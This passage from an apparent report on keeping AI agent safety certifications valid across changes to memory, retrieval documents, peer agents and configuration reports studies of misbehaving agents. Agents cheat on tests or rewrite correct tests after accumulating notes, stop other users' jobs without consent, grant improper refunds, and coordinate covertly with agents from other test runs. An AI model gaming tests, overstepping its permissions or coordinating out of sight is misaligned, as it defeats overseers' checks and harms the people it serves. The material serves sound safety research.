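| Strategies from three rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| The same strategies, with a reminder that memories are only for reference | 66.9% | 13.1% |

A certification based on the first row would have been badly wrong after the agent had done some ordinary bug fixing. Successful attacks rose less than refusals fell, because about a quarter of the requests in the second row ended in neither. The comparison is between an empty memory and a full one, so it can't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of having more text in the context. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, by contrast, a small model became much safer after a run of ordinary tasks.

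In another experiment, closer to the retailer's situation, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which an action had earned good ratings. They then gave models a new request for which that action was wrong. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took that action in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the histories. In one case, an agent that had earned praise for calming patients told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

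They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The timing means little because this was a single simulation with ten questions per test. But a retailer that tests its agent every quarter could miss a similar sudden decline for weeks.

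Liang and colleagues found related effects in newer models. They had agents repair outdated software tests, a task where editing the tests was appropriate, and keep notes on the work. The agents then attempted ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating.

| Model | Change in cheating rate with notes |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +4 pp |
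| Claude Sonnet 5 | +16 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +19 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +45 pp (29% to 74%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 pp (18% to 19%) |

The first four models cheated at nearly the same rate without notes, so a test with an empty memory would have missed the differences between them. Memory could still affect Fable 5, though. After notes from users who had asked for stricter criticism, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes. The researchers tested mostly one family of models and designed the high-stakes scenarios to bring out harm, so these rates are not estimates of what a typical company would see.

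Omissions from memory can also mislead an agent. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes agents that give overly optimistic advice because their memories record the gains from risky investments but none of the losses. A support agent that remembers only well-rated conversations would have the same problem.

### The same model with and without documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers using retrieved documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best matches from English Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the documents. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the eleven models. It separates the runs with documents by whether any of the five documents contained unsafe material.

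| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents were more likely to lead to unsafe answers, but they turned up in only 5.3% of searches. As a result, 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came when it had been given safe documents. Sometimes the model used harmless facts for a harmful purpose, such as turning a document about how police use GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. At other times it drew on its training despite instructions to use only the documents. A single document was enough to change behavior.

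The instructions changed along with the documents, because the model now had to answer from its sources, so some of the effect may come from the new wording. Gemma's good result is partly due to its failure to do the task, since it also refused 22% of harmless questions. A developer who improved its reading of documents might therefore make it less safe.

Refusals also fall when an agent can search, though a wider search does not always lower them further. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia search and with open web search. These are the refusal rates on one of their two sets of harmful requests, using the same agent framework for both kinds of search.

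| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 79% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 85% | 89% |

Most of the fall came with the first source, and moving to the open web made a noticeable difference only for Qwen. On this evidence, giving an agent its first search tool is a bigger change than extending a search it already has. Safety instructions helped in most cases but were unreliable. They raised GPT-4o mini's refusal rate from 89% to 94% with the open web but lowered it from 85% to 76% with Wikipedia.

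The same study concludes that the loss of safety depends little on what the search returns. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) contradict this with a more controlled experiment in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They skipped the search and chose the documents themselves for 346 harmful questions. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
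|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three automated judges also rated how harmful the responses were. All five models gave their most harmful responses when the documents contained the answer and their least harmful when the documents were unrelated, so extra length alone does not explain the problem. Documents on the same topic but without the answer clearly raised the harm only for Qwen. The 2025 finding about safe documents therefore holds for only some models, while the effect of harmful content appeared in all five. The 2026 study ran each test once, and it used fairly small open models because the terms of service for commercial models forbid such questions.

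Some refusals in the tests with unrelated documents shouldn't count as evidence of safety. Without documents, Phi-4 declined a question about a method for causing fatal car accidents because the request was dangerous. When given documents about gardening, it replied that they did not cover the subject. A test would score both replies as refusals, but in the second case the model might answer as soon as someone added a document with the answer. Similarly, a retailer's agent that has never revealed a supplier's prices may never have had a document that lists them.

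Results from attack tests can also fail to carry over. An and colleagues found that hostile prompts tuned on a model without documents failed once retrieval was turned on. A company's retrieval agent can therefore pass an attack test just because the attacks were tuned on a different set-up.

Developers can train a model to search more safely. *SafeSearch* (2025) rewards an agent for both safety and helpfulness, and its version of Qwen2.5 7B refused fewer than 15% of the prompts in a test for excessive caution. But this training changes the model's weights, so developers then have a new model to certify.

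### Facts that go out of date

A note can be accurate and harmless when the agent writes it but become wrong later. In one case from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an agent used an old ZIP code from memory even though the email thread it was answering contained the correction.

*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies a more valuable kind of memory, in which an agent works out an answer in several steps, stores the result and later reuses it in one step. The retailer's agent might combine a product category with the returns policy and store the conclusion that customers can return kettles within 30 days. If the retailer shortens the period to 14 days, the agent will keep giving the old answer.

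Many systems decide whether to trust a memory by counting its successes and failures. A success adds one point, a failure subtracts one, and the system deletes the memory when its score reaches zero. Suppose a change in the facts raises a memory's failure rate from 5% to 25%. The memory still gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points per use on average, so its score keeps rising after it has gone stale. Zhou and colleagues prove that one common counter then has at least an 89% chance of never deleting the memory. For this change, a failure should weigh about seven times as much as a success. With that weighting, the memory loses an average of 7 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 1 point per use once it is stale, but gains 0.6 points per use while it is healthy.

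Their own method certifies each memory separately. The agent keeps reasoning in full while a checker compares the stored answer with the fresh one on a sample of questions. The system starts to rely on the memory once the evidence is strong enough. Whenever it is told that the facts have changed, it discards that evidence and starts again.

The notice matters because an outdated memory can still give correct answers some of the time. Suppose a system needs one more correct answer before it relies on a memory, and the facts change before that check. If the stored answer happens to be right on that question, a system without notice will start relying on an outdated memory. Zhou and colleagues prove that without some information about the changes, no method can keep the chance of such mistakes below a chosen limit in every period between changes. The result applies to memories that are checked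 often enough between changes. A weaker guarantee is still possible without notice, but it covers only decisions based on evidence gathered since the last change.

The researchers tested the method on five open models, editing the facts in a database while the models answered questions from it. The table gives the number of outdated answers per 10,000 questions.

| Share of edits announced | Deleting memories on notice | The same, plus a detector that weighs failures properly |
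|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

With every edit announced, the full method gave no outdated answers.

Checking memories takes time, which limits how much an agent can safely reuse them. According to one formula, a system needs about 59 checked answers to show, with a 5% risk of error, that a memory is right 95% of the time and not just 85%. If the facts behind a memory change on average once every 20 checked uses, the agent could safely rely on it for only about 5% of questions. If they change on average once every 600 checked uses, it could do so for about 91%. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only as the permitted risk approaches zero.

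The method assumes an exact way to check whether an answer is right. A database lookup or a software test can provide this, but few such checks exist for refund decisions that depend on judgment. The notices must also cover changes in how well the agent reasons without the memory, because the method compares the agent's performance with and without it. An edit to the retailer's system prompt might therefore require its own notice. The method can also be too strict when facts change slowly. On real edits to Wikidata, which typically affected about 3% of a memory's answers each year, the simple counters gave more outdated answers than the method but were 3.5 points more accurate overall.

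### Checking a memory before acting on it

A company can check each action just before the agent takes it, instead of deciding in advance which memories to trust. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) places a program between the agent and its tools to do this.

Suppose the agent has a stored note that a customer wants refunds sent to a certain bank account. The program lists possibilities that could make the payment unsafe, for example that the customer has closed the account or that an impostor supplied the number. It scores how badly each possibility fits the evidence, such as the age of the note and recent tool results, and drops those that score above a cutoff. The developer sets the cutoff using past cases in which the truth is known, so that the true possibility is kept at least 95% of the time. The program allows the payment only if it would be safe under every remaining possibility.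 Otherwise it runs a harmless check that could rule out the unsafe ones, such as looking up the current account details. If the check doesn't rule them out, the program waits, refuses the payment or refers it to a person.

An action that is safe under every possibility on the list is safe if the true one is still on it. An unsafe action can therefore get through only if the program has dropped the true possibility, which happens with probability at most α, here 5%. If there is also a probability β that the program never listed the true possibility, the limit becomes α + β.

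In a simulation, an agent that acted on the single most likely possibility did something unsafe in 41.2% of episodes. With SafeCommit, the agent did so in 2.6% of episodes and completed 97.4% of its tasks. Without the extra checks, it was about as safe but completed only 44.7% of its tasks. When the researchers left the true possibility off the list about 10% of the time, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

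The simulation included no language model, and its checks always returned the right answer. The guarantee also assumes that someone has correctly specified which actions are safe under which possibilities, and that past cases resemble new ones. Akewar and Ranjan say that developers should recalibrate when tools, memory policies or tasks change, so this evidence can also become outdated. The limit doesn't cover a whole job either. If an agent takes 20 actions with an independent 5% risk each, the chance of at least one unsafe action is about 64%.

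SafeCommit could still help with the confirmation problem, because a program outside the model runs the check even when a note has led the agent to skip it. As with Cho and Gupta's rule, it is hard to make the program's list of possibilities complete. The list has to include the possibility that a customer's request to stop asking for confirmation applied only to delivery notes.

### Frozen memory, certified updates or an expiry date

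The simplest option is to test the agent with one copy of its memory and then stop it from writing more. If the test tasks were varied enough, the behavior that Liang and colleagues found would then show up in testing or not at all. But the agent would forget every new customer, and the facts in its frozen notes would gradually go out of date. A company could instead freeze only part of the memory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating the stable parts of a learning model from the parts that change. The retailer could similarly freeze the strategies that the agent uses with everyone but let it keep notes on individual customers. Each note would then affect only that customer's conversations, if the scaffold enforces the separation.

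Another option is to certify the rule that updates the memory, much as medical device regulators can approve some future changes in advance. Shao and colleagues write such a rule as θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*), where θ is the agent's current state, τ the record of its latest task and *r* the feedback. In their customer-service simulation, the feedback was a rating, so a good rating for one generous refund could turn it into a policy. Promptfoo's *Agent Memory Misevolution* summarizes research on a rule that scores each stored strategy for safety as well as success and keeps unsafe ones as warnings. This rule looks better, but a company would still have to show that it works with the company's own model, because that model writes and reads the stored notes.

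Testing a rule requires many separate histories. If the retailer simulates one year of customers and then runs 3,000 clean test conversations, it learns mostly about the memory that year produced. It would need about 60 independent simulated years, each ending with an agent that passes, to conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of such years lead to an agent that fails. That is a lot of simulation, though shorter histories need less and could support a certification for a shorter period.

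The retailer could also let the certification expire after a set amount of use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give some support for measuring use by the amount stored, because violations still rose as memory grew after they shuffled the order of past interactions. A sensible limit would be the largest memory the company has tested. But this limit can't protect against a change that happens before it is reached. In Liang and colleagues' study, notes from a single repair session led Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite correct tests in 52% of episodes, compared with 11% without memory. Those tests had caught a broken safeguard. The agent in Shao's simulation went wrong after one refund. Live monitoring might catch such cases.

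A combination of these approaches seems best for the retailer. It could freeze the shared strategies, test the rule for updating customer notes on simulated histories, and let the certification expire once the notes outgrow the longest history tested. It could also keep current addresses and policies out of memory and have the agent look them up each time. It can give its help pages version numbers, so that an edit can trigger a retest of the questions it affects. The open web has no version to freeze, so an agent that searches it needs tests on a wide range of pages, including some that contain material it should not repeat.

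## Changes to the other agents it works with

An agent that works with other agents reads their messages much as it reads its own stored notes, and those agents can change too. For instance, the retailer's agent might ask a courier company's agent where a parcel is. A certification of the retailer's agent alone may not hold once the two exchange messages, nor may a certification of the pair after the courier replaces its agent.

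### The same model alone and in a team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, using five Claude models in turn. The team's manager split each job into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder. The coders could not message one another, and all nine agents ran on the same model.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and to cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both on the test set, which has 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, and since treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, the average is then at least $1,445. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught. The other job was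 to write a news recommender. The most popular articles were mostly false, and the safety score is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

The table shows how far the team's average score fell below the single agent's, with about 30 runs behind most averages.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 pp | −3 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 pp | −17 pp |
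| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 pp | −12 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 pp | −15 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 pp | −14 pp |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, lost the most on one job and the least on the other. A developer who tested Sonnet 4.6 only on the sepsis job would conclude that its single-agent results carry over to teams, but they don't on the recommender job.

Newer models don't reliably fix this. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier version of the sepsis job in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Their Opus 4.1 teams scored about 15 points below a single agent, but the gap was under one point with Opus 4.5. Srinivasan and colleagues then found gaps of about 35 points with the next two Opus models. The comparison is loose because the coders in the earlier study also approved one another's work. Shen and colleagues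 found no consistent gap with the two GPT models they tried, one of which scored poorly even as a single agent.

To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team on the sepsis job. Among runs that matched on all three behaviors, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so these behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, in which each coder finishes its own part and leaves the safety of the whole to someone else. On the news job, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of a 12.4-point gap. Neither result proves that the behaviors caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them.

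Developers usually want a coder to stay within its assigned task, so testing one coder on its part of the work might not reveal a problem.

### What brought the teams back

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team was organized. These are the average gains over the plain team, with the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 pp | +4.3 pp |
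| Safety lead | +26.4 pp | +1.5 pp |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 pp | +5.3 pp |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 pp | +8.5 pp |
| Single agent | +24.1 pp | +12.4 pp |

The manager makes a coder the safety lead, who is responsible for the whole program's safety and may edit any file. The manager writes the specification before dividing the work, and every coder receives it. Only the combination helped reliably, and even with it, Opus 4.6 scored 8 points lower on the news job than it did as a single agent. The group chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Reviews by specialists, fellow coders or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems.

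The two remedies that worked together are a few sentences in the agents' instructions. If a company certifies a team with a safety lead and later gives that agent ordinary coding work to save money, it removes what the result depended on. Each agent's role therefore belongs in the record of the certified configuration, along with its model and tools.

### Work divided among sub-agents

Dividing a task can also hide its purpose from the agents that carry it out. Ding, Zhai and colleagues wrote 300 ordinary-looking computer tasks for *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026). In each, something in the surroundings, such as a phishing page, made the obvious course of action harmful. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of tasks when it worked alone, and on 92.7% when GPT-5 planned the work and gave Claude one piece at a time.

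The researchers then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but carried out in the team. When they gave it the original requests again, it did harm on 27.9% of them. When they gave it the planner's complete list of steps instead, it did harm on 79.1%. Seeing every step at once was evidently not enough for the model to recognize the danger. They selected these tasks because the two set-ups had given different results, so the effect across all tasks is smaller. The planner also refused 15 out of 80 tasks when it had to hand over the whole task at once, but only 5 when it handed over two steps at a time. A developer might change the number of steps handed over at a time just to make the agent faster.

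*Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests that are divided among files and sub-agents. It scored five models in 11 conditions, with higher scores being worse, and found that one model's result is a poor guide to another's. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.591 in one arrangement with sub-agents, while Qwen3.6-Plus resisted the attack in all 11 conditions. Gemma 4 did worse when one agent read the divided request, but its scores with sub-agents stayed near zero. That could mean that the sub-agents made it safer, or just that they failed to reassemble the request.

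### Agents that serve different people

The members of those teams shared one goal, but the retailer's agent and the courier's agent serve different companies. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator acting for everyone with a separate agent for each person, in 77 scenarios where several people share a limited resource. The separate agents could message one another. The first two rows of the table give the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible. The third gives the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient who lost the slot.

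| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, a shared food order or booking, the coordinator honored one person's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Some of those requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

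Most of these figures measure how well the group did, not how much harm it caused, but the study also recorded conduct that a certifier would care about. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Another model judged consent, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones. A test with one agent and one user could not have revealed this conduct, because no one else would have had jobs to stop.

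Adding agents to a group or giving them a way to communicate also changes results. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents had a success rate of 81.0% without direct messages and 69.5% with them.

In the food and booking tasks, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's context in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a program that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honored the request in 73.1% of the runs, compared with 45.5% when they repeated them without the program. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, although a lead had helped with the computing budget. A company therefore can't assume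 that a remedy certified in one setting will work in another.

### Replacing one member

Replacing one agent can greatly change how a certified group behaves. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), three agents solve hard math problems separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. With three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, 89% of changed answers were wrong. When an honest agent running gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy, the figure fell to 35%. When the replacement was told to argue for a wrong answer, the figure was 90%.

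The last figure understates the harm done by the hostile newcomer, because it also made the honest agents change their answers in 44% of cases instead of 12%. Changes to a wrong answer therefore rose from 11% to about 40% of all cases. By the end of the debate, the honest agents' accuracy was 22%, compared with 42% with three copies of Llama.

A replacement agent's own safety record doesn't show whether it will make the group more or less safe. When working alone on tasks set by Ding and colleagues, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model for operating computers, did harm on 95% of them, compared with 73% for Sonnet. Yet when it replaced Sonnet as the operator in a team where Sonnet was also the planner, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 90.7% to 83.3%, calculated from the published results. The rate may have fallen only because the smaller model failed at more of the tasks. With GPT-5 as planner,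 the same replacement made almost no difference.

Replacing one agent with a cheaper one can make the whole system less safe. Wang and Mannby's *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested two commercial coding tools with misleading material. Using a cheaper sub-agent raised errors from 0 to 20 in 180 trials with one tool, and from 1 to 44 with the other, although the main model stayed the same. A stronger replacement can also cause problems. When *TeamTR* (2026) substituted a larger, newer model for the smallest member of a team that had trained together, the team's score on a math contest initially fell by 18%. Adapting the new model to the team's conventions beforehand largely prevented the drop. This result concerns performance, but safety behavior that depends on the same conventions could fail for the same reason.

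### Why peers are the hardest part to certify

The retailer can freeze its own prompt but not the courier's agent. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that the specialist agents in such systems often come from entirely different companies. The courier may change its model without telling anyone, and whatever its agent writes goes into the context of the retailer's agent. The share of conversations that the change can affect therefore includes every conversation in which the two agents talk.

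The list of peers may also be incomplete. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing a real cyberattack by pointing to what its peers were doing. It also describes a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents from other test runs, although nobody had designed those agents to work together.

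Even a complete record of each agent's behavior can fail to predict how a group of agents will perform. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services, and each agent's prompt included a number. The researchers used the same set of prompts twice, first giving all nine agents in a group the same number and then giving them different ones. In two models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate both times, but the groups' results differed markedly. Agents with the same input tend to make the same choice at the same time, which tests of individual agents can't show.

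Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With *n* interchangeable types of agent there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten types make 45 pairs, as well as 120 groups of three. If each pair and each group of three needed the 3,000 clean conversations that support a limit of one failure in a thousand, the pairs would take 135,000 conversations and the groups of three another 360,000. Updating one type puts the results for 9 pairs and 36 groups of three in doubt. If each type changes once a month, the company has to run 90 pair tests a month.

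These counts are low because they leave out teams made of one type of agent, like those in *Aligning AI Teams*, and ignore roles. If it matters which agent plans and which carries out the plan, the 45 pairs become 90.

Passing all 45 pair tests would not show that groups of three are safe. Suppose one agent can open customer accounts, another can record purchases and a third can refund recorded purchases. Together they can pay a refund to a customer who doesn't exist, but no two of them can. Given a full list of the agents' capabilities, Spera's calculation can check whether a group of any size is unable to do something, without running the agents. Checking a claim about what agents tend to do still requires running the group.

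### Groups that are safer than their members

Some groups do better than their members would alone. Nilayam and colleagues also studied a debate that already had a hostile member, and replaced one honest Llama agent with an honest agent from another model family. The share of problems that all the honest agents answered correctly at first but at least one later got wrong fell from 31% to 6%. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) found that attacks succeeded slightly less often when more agents worked on the same subtask, and that using more kinds of model also helped. In the clinic, separate Opus 5 agents with better instructions succeeded in 95.3% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. However, the critic scaffold in Gringras's study left average safety almost unchanged.

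This is a good reason to design groups for safety and to certify them as groups. But one group's certification doesn't carry over to another, since a company could lose the benefit by replacing the agent from another model family with one more copy of its usual model.

### Certifying the interface between agents

A company could certify a contract for each type of agent, stating what it may send and receive, instead of certifying every pairing. Ten types would then need ten contracts, and a new version of one type would need one new check. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) proposes this form of assume-guarantee reasoning for groups of agents, but notes that no general framework yet exists for arbitrary groups. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, guarantees proved at the interface hold for any agent behind it. If a payment provider changes its access policy, an engineer can trace which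 contracts relied on the old policy.

The most useful contract for the retailer may be very narrow. If its agent can send the courier only a tracking number and receive only a status from a fixed list, the courier can replace its agent every week and no replacement could talk the retailer's agent into anything. A false "delivered" could still trigger a wrong decision about a refund, so the retailer still has to assume that statuses are accurate and check that assumption separately.

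A contract on format offers much less protection once agents exchange ordinary sentences. The hostile agent in Nilayam and colleagues' debates obeyed the same length limit and output format as the honest ones, so an interface check on those would not have caught it. The sepsis teams also did not need to break any rule about messages to produce a program that missed patients.

Joining two interfaces can also create a safety gap, even if each is sound on its own. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes an action that requires a person's consent under one communication protocol. If a bridge routes the action through a second protocol with no consent step, the action goes ahead without consent. The bridge therefore needs certification too.

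Where free text is unavoidable, the retailer could test its agent with three stand-ins for the courier's agent: one honest, one careless and one that tries to mislead it. If the retailer's agent keeps to its refund policy with all three, an ordinary update to the courier's agent is less of a worry. These tests would not show what the two real agents can do together, so the retailer still needs to know whether the courier's agent has gained a new capability, such as a way to publish the addresses it receives.

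## Change-impact analysis in safety-critical software

When the courier updates its agent or the retailer adds a refund tool, someone has to decide which old test results still apply. Engineers who maintain aircraft software have made similar decisions for decades, because an aircraft usually stays in service much longer than any one version of its software. They use change-impact analysis, a documented procedure for tracing what a change can affect and deciding which checks to repeat.

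### How aviation handles a change

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more thorough checks for programs whose failure could cause more harm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, accepts the standard as one way to comply with its rules. Developers who follow the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) must analyze the impact of any change to approved software, run the checks the analysis calls for, and record the results.

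A chapter of the FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), written for the previous version of the standard, describes the analysis more fully. The FAA left the chapter out when it revised the order in 2018, but the steps still show how the method works.

If an engineer changes a filter that smooths airspeed readings, they list the requirements that mention the filter, the code that implements them and the tests that check that code. They then look for unedited parts that the change could affect and add those to the list. These include the stall warning, which uses the smoothed airspeed. The FAA names about ten kinds of analysis, and most have a rough equivalent for an agent.

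| Analysis | What the aircraft engineer looks for | A similar question about the retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Requirements, code and tests linked to the change | Which safety claims and tests involve refunds? |
| Data flow | Components that now receive different data | Does the order lookup now return staff notes? |
| Control flow | Components that now run in a different order | Can a refund now go ahead before the identity check? |
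| Timing | Tasks that could miss a deadline | Do slower tool calls now run into a time limit? |
| Memory | How much spare memory remains | Does a longer prompt make the scaffold shorten conversations sooner? |
| Development environment | A new compiler version or setting | Has a supplier updated the library that formats tool calls? |
| Partitioning | Damage to the barriers between components | Can any tool call now bypass the payment gate? |

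The order gives rough thresholds for some of these. For example, a change might endanger safety if it leaves less than 5% of memory or 10% of processing time spare. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) adds configuration data to the list, especially settings that switch functions on or off. An agent's system prompt is arguably closer to configuration data than to code, so an aviation engineer would not exempt it from analysis just because it contains no program.

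The engineer then decides what to verify again. Edited components need the full set of checks for their level of risk. Components that are affected but unedited need tests of their functions and connections to other components. The rest can keep their approval. ARP4754B, a standard for whole aircraft systems, uses similar categories. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, developers label each element as new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected. In the retailer's April agent, the refund tool is new, the system prompt is modified, and the order database is unmodified and unaffected. The model is affected, although a list of edited files would not include it.

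The analysis also determines how closely the FAA supervises the change. The developer documents and verifies a minor change without further oversight, but the FAA or its representative reviews the analysis and plan for a major one. Under the order, counting lines of code can't settle whether a change is major or minor. That seems right for agents too, given how much a single added sentence mattered in *History Anchors*. One of the FAA's examples of a possible minor change is a new setting within a range that the original tests covered, but such a change isn't minor if the system has had problems in service or has a new use.

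Software can need fresh approval even if nobody has edited it. In the FAA's example, someone moves an air data computer, which calculates speed and altitude, from a piston-engined plane flying below 14,500 feet to a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet.

### Modification rules in industry and cars

IEC 61508 also requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies safety-related software. If the change affects safety, the developers go back to the affected stage of development and repeat the work from there. The standard grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 by how much they must reduce risk. At higher levels, it recommends more strongly that developers recheck affected modules and revalidate the complete system.

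ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, requires developers to establish at the start whether they are building something new, modifying an existing system, or putting an existing system into a new environment. Developers therefore need to do an impact analysis even when they move an unmodified system into a new environment.

Suppliers of car parts often don't know which car their product will go into. ISO 26262 lets them develop a part as a "safety element out of context", meaning they write down what they assume about its surroundings and show that the part is safe under those assumptions. A chip maker might assume, for example, that the car has a separate circuit that restarts the chip within a tenth of a second if it stops responding. Each car maker that uses the chip has to confirm that its design includes such a circuit. If it doesn't, the car maker analyzes the difference, which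 may be harmless or may require a change to the car or the chip.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning with a clear division of responsibility. A vendor of customer-service agents could similarly state that its safety claims assume every payment passes through a gate that checks the amount and recipient. The retailer could confirm that by inspecting its own software. The vendor might also have to assume that nothing in the retailer's prompt, help pages or customer notes encourages the agent to skip checks. The retailer could not confirm this just by reading the text, because harmless-looking notes led agents to skip checks in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

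### Choosing which tests to repeat

After engineers work out what a change affects, they must choose which tests to run. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) describes a way to choose them automatically. Its first example is a short program, with three tests, that reads numbers from a file and returns their average. A programmer adds a line to the part that handles invalid input and accidentally deletes a line from the part that handles valid numbers.

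| Input | Correct output | Does the test reach changed code? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty file | 0 | No | Skip |
| −1 | Error | Yes, the new line for invalid input | Rerun |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Yes, the place where a line is missing | Rerun |

The method needs a record of the path that each test took through the old program. It maps which statement can follow which in each version, then follows both maps together from the start. Wherever the next statement differs, it selects every test that reached that point in the old version. It therefore detects deleted lines as well as new ones, whereas many earlier methods would have missed one of the two tests in this example.

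A skipped test goes through exactly the same statements as before. If everything else is also the same, it must give the same output, and that output was correct last time. Rothermel and Harrold use this reasoning to prove that their method selects every existing test that could reveal a fault in the new version. The proof requires three conditions:

- Each test is still valid, meaning that its input is still allowed and its expected output is still correct.
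- The old program finished and gave the correct output on every test.
- Everything else that could affect the result is the same in both rounds of testing, including the machine, the data and the settings.

The guarantee covers only existing tests. If the programmer adds a function that no existing test reaches, the method may select nothing, and someone has to write new tests. Selection also saves money only if the analysis costs less than running the tests it avoids, and for some changes it avoids none. When Rothermel and Harrold put a new check at the start of the program, every test passes through it, so the method selects all three.

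### How security certificates handle new versions

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which independent laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smart cards. Vendors have to release new versions often, and fully evaluating each one would be slow. The scheme therefore has rules for carrying a certificate's assurance over to a later version. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) describes the aim as getting certified products to buyers "in a timely and efficient manner".

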